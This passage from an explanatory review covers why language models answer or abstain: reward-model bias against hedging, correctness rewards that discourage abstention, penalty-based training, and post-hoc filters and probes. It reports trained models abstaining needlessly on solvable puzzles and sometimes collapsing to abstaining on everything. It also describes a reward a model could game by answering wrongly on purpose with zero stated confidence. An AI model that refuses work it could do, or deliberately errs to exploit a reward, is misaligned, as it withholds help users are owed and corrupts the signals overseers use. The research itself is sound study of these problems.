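The first rule stopped slightly fewer traces of both kinds. Telling the models to answer only if confident was much less effective, with abstention rates of 0.5% to 12.2%. Limiting length alone also worked less well, which suggests that the doubt expressed in a trace is more informative than its length.

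Stopping a model does not by itself make it abstain, however. Xie and colleagues do not specify what happens after a stop, so the table's comparison assumes that a developer turns every stop into "I don't know" or a request for more information. The method also depends on the model writing down its doubts in a trace long enough to be checked. It worked least well on UMWP because many traces there ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

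Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained models to stop reasoning once they had determined whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and reasoning traces became 44% shorter. The training also rewarded correct abstention directly, and about 60% of its examples were unanswerable, so shorter reasoning may not explain the improvement.

Temperature mostly adds noise around the boundary between answering and abstaining. Setting it to zero makes replies more repeatable, but a model that assigns slightly more probability to a false answer than to any other reply will then give that answer every time. Answer format and reasoning can move the boundary because they change the text from which the model computes its reply. A stopping rule moves it from outside the model.

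## How preference training and correctness rewards favour answering

A model already has some tendency to answer or abstain before prompts, answer formats and stopping rules affect it. Developers shape much of that tendency after pretraining by rewarding some replies over others. Rewarding only correct answers has lowered abstention in controlled comparisons. The effect of preference training is less clear, because reward models give low scores to expressions of doubt, yet models often abstain more after this training.

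### Where a bias against doubt could enter

A bias toward answering could first enter when raters compare replies. A rater who doesn't check facts may prefer a reply that gives a wrong date to one that says "I don't know", because the wrong date looks helpful. Careful raters can also create this bias if few prompts are unanswerable, because abstaining is then almost always the worse reply.

The reward model gives each reply a score R, and in standard training the predicted probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

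P(A preferred) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function given earlier.

If raters reject hedged replies more often for any reason, such as that hedged answers tend to be weaker, the reward model can fit their choices better by giving hedges low scores.

Even a small penalty for expressing doubt can have a large effect when the language model is trained towards high scores, if the penalty is the same on every question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant, trains the language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model, so a bias in those comparisons affects the language model directly.

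### How raters and reward models treat doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that expressed uncertainty. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and raters chose plain statements a little more often than emphatic ones.

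These texts differed in more than their wording, so the figures don't show that raters disliked doubt itself. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested wording more directly. They showed people a trivia question and only the opening of an AI system's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the answer. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but after a hedge they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A false answer can therefore seem confident without emphatic wording.

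The reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger tendency than the raters. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, again with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with added certainty 0.82, and openings with added doubt −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings gives a predicted 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. Training may have amplified the raters' weak tendency, but replies that break off before the answer are also unlike the texts the reward model learned from. Because these replies contained no answer, the scores can't show whether the model would rank a plain false answer above a hedged true one.

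In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of complete replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence rating to each reply, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even for replies that RewardBench marks as the worse of the pair.

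Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and the older one from Zhou and colleagues' study. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on maths and general knowledge questions. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

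Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's activations separately for hedged and direct replies, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. After this change, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently had information about their own reliability that the penalty on hedging had masked. The study didn't examine how much of the bias a language model picks up during preference training.

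All three studies tested expressions of confidence or doubt, and none scored "I don't know" as a response. A hedged answer still supplies an answer, so a reward model might score an abstention even lower for being unhelpful, or higher than a false answer if raters had rewarded honest abstentions. The bias against hedging makes a bias against abstention plausible but doesn't show it directly.

### A correction that lowers stated confidence

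Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the bias. One retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence ratings. The reward model learns to score the reply people chose higher when its confidence rating is high, and the reply they rejected higher when its rating is low. This method requires no answer key, but it uses people's preferences as a stand-in for correctness.

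The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence rating, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If it scores 1 point below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 points and stating 20% adds 0.6.

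The table gives their results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Separation measures how well stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as before (0.5 is chance).

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 0.589 |
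| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 0.582 |
| With the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 0.557 |
| With the adjusted reward | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 0.584 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy, but they mostly lowered the model's confidence on all questions. Separation didn't improve, so the model's stated confidence was still a poor guide to which questions it should decline.

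Ordinary preference training also reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons with the fine-tuned model, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it harms calibration. Their results on school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning suggest why the error fell. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was always overconfident, its average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, which is 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Its confidence rose slightly, but its accuracy rose much more, so the gap between them narrowed.

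### Calibration can worsen without a lower threshold

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which compared the probability the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the broader conclusion that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

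Moon found the same pattern in four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a version from each training stage. Between the version fine-tuned on examples and the preference-trained version, the average probability of the chosen option rose by about 9 percentage points relative to accuracy, which hardly changed. The rise was consistent with a general sharpening of the probabilities, like lowering the temperature, which adds no information about the question.

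Temperature scaling removed almost all of the difference, leaving a change in calibration error of at most 1.5 points between the two stages in any family. Confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well at both stages, so it could still be used to choose which questions to decline. A developer who applied a fixed cut-off to the raw probabilities would see the model answer more often, but could correct this by recalibrating.

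Sharpening also leaves the most probable token unchanged, so it doesn't by itself turn an abstention into an answer. In all four model families, scores under a stated abstention rule improved from fine-tuning to preference training, even as confidence became less calibrated. So a calibration plot like GPT-4's is, on its own, poor evidence that preference training made a model less willing to abstain. Moon's comparison is also limited, because the stages differ in data as well as training method.

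Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence in how models word their replies. When asked to indicate their confidence, pretrained versions of older GPT-3 and Llama 2 models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions with preference training expressed certainty more often. This fits the reward model's bias, but both versions still gave answers, so the result doesn't show that preference training changed how often the models abstained.

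### Why a correctness reward treats abstention as an error

A plain correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, has the model write several replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, and a group of eight contains three right answers, three wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each right answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong answer or abstention is 0.375 below it. The six answers total 3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = 0.75 above the average, and the two abstentions total 0.75 below it. Training therefore makes answering more likely on this question, although half of the answers were wrong.

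Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a general formula for the push between two kinds of reply. If h is the probability that the model answers and n is the number of replies in the group, the expected push towards answering is

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (average reward for answering − average reward for abstaining).

With a plain correctness reward, the last bracket is p, the chance that an answer is right, so the push never favours abstention. It is zero if p is zero, or if the model always answers or always abstains, which leaves nothing to compare.

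This last case includes unanswerable questions. If a maths problem lacks a necessary number, every reply earns 0, so training on it would neither encourage nor discourage abstention. But the problems used for this training normally have answers. As Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis makes explicit, an update on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others, to the extent that they depend on the same parameters in the same way. A model that learns to stop abstaining on difficult but solvable problems may therefore also stop abstaining on unsolvable ones.

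### Models before and after correctness rewards

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using two models that had only been pretrained and two that had already learned to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had answers, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. In the prompts, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

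They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: school maths problems, competition problems that another model had altered to make them unsolvable, and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Abstention fell in every model on every set, including the factual questions, even though the training contained only maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the school maths problems before training and 8% after. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained model abstained on at most 9% of the questions.

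Shi and colleagues counted an abstention only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its final answer box. A model that explained what was missing but left out the phrase would not be counted as abstaining, so abstention may have fallen less than the results suggest. Reinforcement learning on maths need not cause such a fall. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and models were rewarded for abstaining on them, three of the four models abstained on about 80% of the unanswerable school problems.

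Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The last stage, which used correctness rewards for maths and for instructions that a program can check, lowered abstention in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

This comparison is better evidence about correctness rewards than the 24% average drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report for reasoning models. That average comes from two models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, which learned from written examples of reasoning and did not themselves receive correctness rewards. They may have copied from those examples a habit of always reaching an answer.

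The strongest evidence that the reward itself matters comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same data and with almost the same settings, but with different penalties for wrong answers. They gave the model logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, and the prompt allowed it to reply "I don't know". The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained, even on hard puzzles, and got about 15% of all puzzles wrong. The copy trained with a 1-point penalty abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and fewer than 2% of its replies were wrong.

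Naboulsi's study of invented citations lacked this kind of experiment. The experiment tested one small model on artificial puzzles, but the same researchers also found the pattern in a larger model on competition maths.

The copy trained with a penalty learned to tell hard puzzles from easy ones well enough to abstain mostly on the hard ones. The copy trained without one started from the same weights, so it could presumably have learned to do this too, but its reward did not encourage it. This suggests that it answered more because its threshold for answering was lower than because it couldn't estimate difficulty. Kirichenko and colleagues found uncertainty in reasoning traces before confident final answers, which supports the same explanation. Neither study measured confidence separately before and after correctness training, so confidence may also have risen.

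### Post-training also teaches abstention

Pretrained models seldom abstain, which suggests that post-training does not only discourage abstention. Shi and colleagues' four models all began with low abstention rates on unanswerable questions, including the two that had only been pretrained. The text that models learn to imitate in pretraining seldom contains replies that decline to answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in Tülu 3, fine-tuning on examples and then preference training mostly raised abstention above the pretrained model's level, including on questions with false premises or unknown answers. The main exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. Abstention on these fell sharply during fine-tuning on examples. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. A model can therefore learn to abstain on one kind of question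 while becoming more willing to answer another.

The rise in abstention after preference training is hard to explain if reward models penalise all expressions of doubt. Raters may dislike a hesitant answer to an ordinary question but approve of a clear statement that a question has a false premise. Such a statement can be direct and helpful, so a bias against hedging need not lower its score. Nobody has yet tested this by scoring both kinds of reply with the same reward model.

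Post-training can also teach too much abstention. Ling and colleagues found that models chose "Unknown" on solvable logic problems. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 and concluded that this habit emerges through instruction tuning. The model has learned when abstaining looks appropriate, but not how to tell whether the problem calls for it.

Even training on examples of abstention can make a model abstain less. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which used questions about dates and periods, fine-tuning reduced both needless and correct abstentions. A lower threshold for answering would produce both changes. Reinforcement learning increased correct abstentions on the easier questions, but on the harder set the model largely stopped abstaining and gave more false answers.

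The effect also varies between models given the same kind of training. Suresh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples strongly raised refusals in every image-reading model they tested, but after DPO the refusal rate was 31% in one model and 89% in another.

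## Training that gives credit for abstaining

Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know, either with labelled examples or with rewards that score a wrong answer below no answer. Models trained this way give fewer false answers. However, in the most careful comparison so far, the best of these methods had an advantage because its answers were better, and a separate filter was about as good at choosing which answers to withhold.

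### Labelling what the model knows

*R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, first has the model answer a set of questions and checks each answer. The researchers then write a training example for every question, containing the reference answer, a question about certainty, and either "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model can therefore learn correct answers and the expression of uncertainty together. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches plain refusals such as "I do not know the answer". In tests on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, those trained with this variant refused nearly all unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely refused.

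The labels describe the model as it was before this training. After training on the reference answers, the model may be able to state some of the facts marked "unsure". Any later version of the model also needs new labels. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring replies that the model produces during training.

### Rewards that put a price on errors

*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the rule derived earlier, a model then scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the example the paper highlights, false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. If both pairs of figures come from the same test, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and abstentions from 7.7% to 24.0%, which would mean the model learned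 to answer better as well as to abstain more.

Mohamadi and colleagues make the penalty adjustable, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their logic-puzzle experiment, described in the previous section, compared no penalty with a penalty of 1. They also trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems:

| Penalty for an error | Best threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
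|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first point of penalty removed about five wrong answers per hundred problems and lost less than one right answer. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 more wrong answers and lost 19 right ones. If an error really is as bad as losing 10 points, that is still a net gain (25 points gained for 19 lost), but few users of a maths assistant would want it.

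High penalties also made training less stable on the logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Some of the abstentions were unnecessary. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 always abstained on two puzzles that the copy trained without a penalty had solved in more than 85% of attempts. On another puzzle, the copy trained with the penalty found the same contradiction that had led the other copy to the solution, but it then abstained, writing that it was stuck. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that 59% of them included a reference to time or effort as a reason.

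They also tried to train a single model to handle every penalty by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than this one, so the single model had mostly learned to act as if the penalty were always average.

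### How a group of replies becomes a training signal

Standard GRPO adds a step to the calculation in the previous section. It divides the difference between each reply's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the reply's *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

Suppose a model replies to one question eight times, with five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions. The advantages depend on the penalty:

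| Penalty for an error | Average reward | Each right answer | Each abstention | The wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 10 | −0.625 | +0.46 | +0.18 | −2.63 |

The model gets this question right in five of six attempts, or 83% of the time. Training therefore discourages abstaining when the penalty is 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, but encourages it when the penalty is 10, which raises the threshold to 91%.

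A group of replies must include both answers and abstentions to show which is better. Terven and colleagues use an equivalent reward with a threshold t, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. If all eight replies are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the change.

### Why a different reward may not change the answer rate

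*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* varied the reward for abstaining in TruthRL, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and found that this gave little control over how often the models answered. At −1, where abstaining is as bad as an error, they answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped sharply. Raising the reward further, up to 0, changed that share little and not always in the expected direction, although it raises the best confidence threshold for answering from 5% to 50%.

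In the paper's main experiments, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of TriviaQA questions under these rewards. The share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how a fixed reward for abstaining can push the answer rate to an extreme. They give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value r, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Training then discourages abstaining on a question whenever the share of attempted answers that are right exceeds r. They call this a bias towards overconfidence, but for a single question, answering in that case also earns the higher expected reward.

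Hard questions cause a more serious problem. In a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, with r at 0.8, the average reward is 0.425. The right answer is 0.575 above that average, and the three abstentions are together 1.125 above it, so training reinforces abstaining about twice as much in total as solving the problem. As abstentions become more common, the model has fewer chances to find right answers and learn from them. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on difficult maths with r at 0.5 or more, abstention rose to 100% during training. It stayed near 0% in Qwen3-8B, which was already good at maths.

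Their method, UCPO, calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without the abstentions. Each abstention then gets the right answers' advantage multiplied by

g = [W/(A + W)] × (1 − A) − [R/(R + W)] × A,

where R, W and A are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the group above, g is about 0.28 and the three abstentions together get about 15% less encouragement than the right answer. Because g falls as abstentions become more common, they are less likely to take over.

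After training with UCPO, Llama abstained on 39% of maths problems, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 19% to 28%. Without the adaptive multiplier, it abstained on about 80%. But g depends on how common each kind of reply is, not on a stated penalty for errors, so developers can't choose a threshold with UCPO either.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can become stuck after it has almost stopped answering. Let h be the probability that it answers, calculated from an internal score v with the logistic function. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The combined push on v is

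h(1 − h) × [expected reward for answering − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the anchor. When h is 50%, the factor h(1 − h) is 0.25. When h is 0.01%, it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. It multiplies both the reward and the anchor, so neither can quickly bring the model back to answering.

This is mainly harmful when the model also stops answering questions it would get right. That can happen because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it not to answer difficult ones can also lower v on easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions where answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 test questions that it could answer well fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time,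 so it had learned to abstain rather than lost its knowledge. In a control run without the reward signal from the difficult questions, the median stayed at 100%.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward can hide this failure because it rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering.

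Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when the model rarely answers. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty for being wrong is 1 or 10. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.6. Training then encourages answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

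Che and colleagues' analysis fits Mohamadi and colleagues' model, which abstained on everything, better than it fits TruthRL, whose models settled at answering between about 20% and 90% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which the division doesn't distort, and that its training data may not make answering everything a losing choice. A milder form of the same effect could explain the stable rates, because once a model nearly always or nearly never answers a question, a different reward has little influence on it. Alternatively, the model may be nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, in which case thresholds of 25% and 75% would select almost the same ones. The experiments with different rewards don't distinguish between these explanations.

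### Better answers or better abstentions?

Comparing an abstaining model with its starting model can be misleading, because a model that withholds answers at random also gives fewer wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore compares methods at the same coverage, meaning that they give the same number of answers. Training determines the coverage of a model trained to abstain, so the researchers adjust a filter's threshold to match it.

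They then split risk into parts. If r₀ is the starting model's error rate and c is the coverage, then

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model would have got wrong.

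Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the trained model abstains on 40, of which it would have got 32 wrong. That leaves 18 errors among 60 answers. If training also corrects five of the wrong answers and makes two of the right ones wrong, 15 errors remain, so the risk is 15/60, or 25%. The formula gives the same result: 0.5/0.6 − 3/60 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 0.25.

The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.29% of the questions that models trained with TruthRL declined to answer were ones the starting model would have got wrong. A filter based on *semantic entropy*, which samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 84.64% without training the model. TruthRL's advantage was in the questions it did answer, where its average G_ans was 5.07%.

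How good TruthRL looks depends heavily on the filter it is compared with. A filter based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached only 59.47%, and one that asked the model whether its answer was true reached 74.84%. Compared with either, TruthRL would appear to have learned to recognise its own errors unusually well. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 initially got about 40% of the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would score about 40%. The token-probability filter scored 44%, TruthRL 86% and semantic entropy 87%.

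TruthRL had therefore learned to choose well when to abstain. The result shows only that it did so no better than a good filter could on the starting model.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, a developer could train a model only to answer accurately, then use a separate measure of confidence to decide which answers to show. The same researchers call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". Training gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

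The best version used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right. The table gives average risk across the nine combinations of model and dataset, with coverage matched separately to each trained method:

| Method trained to abstain | Its risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
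| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the untrained model. UCPO's higher accuracy on the questions it answers is therefore weak evidence that it chooses well when to abstain, because answering fewer questions can also raise that accuracy.

Averaged over all three abstention rewards, TAPS had only 1.5 percentage points less risk than TruthRL, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, where TAPS had about 5 points less risk. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average.

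Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons between the trained and starting models, with the same kind of filter on both. But it often made Llama's own confidence signals less useful. The probe stayed more useful because the researchers refitted it after training. Developers may therefore need to refit a filter tuned to an earlier version of a model before using it on a new version.

### A separate selector for Qwen3-14B

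Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained a copy of it, with a small set of added parameters, to predict which of four candidate answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions were right. This selector then scored the original model's answers. They recalibrated the scores on 500 other questions and showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the requested threshold, 65% or 85%.

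The selector had higher average coverage on TriviaQA than a filter based on the original model's recalibrated P(True) (30.9% versus 20.2%) and lower risk (14.5% versus 23.0%). At the 65% threshold, coverage hardly changed, but risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter showed only two answers to 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9% of questions. Fitting a simple recalibration to the same training labels brought no gain, so the selector had learned to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

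They also trained Qwen3-14B itself by reinforcement learning in four ways, with three runs of each. The variants changed the size of the comparison group, whether the model saw each question with one threshold or several, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes consistently helped. Making the reward follow the threshold, for example, helped in two runs and hurt in the third. Even the best variant scored below the original filter on average.

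The trained models also responded weakly to the requested threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by about 2 percentage points, even in the variant whose reward did not depend on the prompt.

Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions and replies of at most 32 tokens, while the selector learned from all 2,000 questions. This small test shows that a selector can be the better choice with modest resources, but not that reinforcement learning would fail with more data or longer reasoning.

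The selector, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated only on TriviaQA, did not transfer well to a second dataset, NQ-Open. It answered 9.5% of those questions and got 43% of its answers wrong. Its average score was −0.012, worse than the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining, though better than the original filter's −0.031. Part of the loss came from the exact-match grading rule, which rejected some correct answers. After a partial human review, the score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show whether the selector was worse than always abstaining.

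### Where to make the decision

Mohamadi and colleagues provide the strongest direct evidence for training a model to decide for itself when to abstain. They compared their maths models with one trained to state its confidence, which they counted as abstaining when that confidence fell below the best threshold for each wrong-answer penalty. The results were close at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, their own model got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, while the comparison model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong.

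The filter in this comparison was fairly crude. Thresholds of 67% and 83% gave almost identical results, so the model probably rarely stated a confidence between them. Mohamadi and colleagues also applied the thresholds to the model's stated confidence without the recalibration that Terven and colleagues used. A probe might have narrowed the gap.

They also argue that a model working on a long problem often has to decide whether to abstain before it has an answer to judge. A model trained with the penalty can learn when further work isn't worth the risk of an error, while an outside filter has to wait for a finished answer. Abstentions can also be used to pass problems to other models. When Mohamadi and colleagues passed each maths problem from the most cautious copy to bolder ones until one answered, they got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. A majority vote over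 16 attempts by the copy trained without a penalty got 91.1%.

The main advantage of an outside filter is that a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model, so the same model can serve a cautious medical application and a casual quiz with different thresholds. Semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers, while a probe takes little compute to run but needs answers labelled right or wrong to train it. Adding a filter to a model already trained to abstain gives only partial control, because the filter can withhold more answers but can't recover those the model never gave.

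As a compromise, Che and colleagues propose training the model to report its confidence but not to decide when to abstain. The model must answer every training question and report a confidence c. It receives a reward of 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for being right.

The extra reward for a right answer is needed to keep the model from answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right could average at most 0.79 by reporting its confidence honestly, but it could score 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With 2 extra points for a right answer, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still scores 1.

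On the mixture of questions that had led Qwen2.5-1.5B to stop answering, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. The researchers measured the model's confidence with a probe, so they have not shown that the method works with confidence the model states in words.

The comparisons between trained abstention and outside filters all used questions with known answers. They show how well each approach handles gaps in a model's knowledge, but not whether a filter fitted to such questions would notice when a question has a false premise or leaves out a necessary fact. The evidence for training on these flawed questions is more direct. It comes from R-Tuning's refusal variant and from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Song, Shi and Zhao rewarded models for abstaining on unsolvable maths problems.

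## Signals inside the model: familiar names and answerability

A probe can filter a model's answers only if the model's activations contain some sign of whether it can answer. Researchers have found such signs, often before the model writes its first token. The best-studied sign is a response to familiar names, which in some models seems to suppress an "I can't answer" reply. It is less certain that models use these signs when they reply, and some of the signs may reflect only the wording of the question.

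### Three ways to read activations

The simplest kind of probe is *linear*, meaning that it scores activations along a single direction. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and graded the result. The probe is the direction from the average activations for wrong answers to the average for right ones:

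w = μ_right − μ_wrong.

A new question with activations h gets the score

(h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where m is the midpoint between the averages. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), m is (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) scores +0.5, on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

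The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the probability that a random question from one group scores higher than a random question from the other (0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect).

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without any labels. It rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features, and its training typically minimises

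(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how strongly to favour using few features. The autoencoder in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes each vector of 2,048 numbers with 50 features out of 32,768. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The labels are interpretations, and the reconstruction can be poor. Kazei's autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

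An *attribution graph* traces which features led to a particular reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement, with 30 million features, for the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. For each prompt, they kept the original attention patterns, added terms for the replacement's errors, and calculated how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output. They then dropped weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement, so they tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those.

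### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other.

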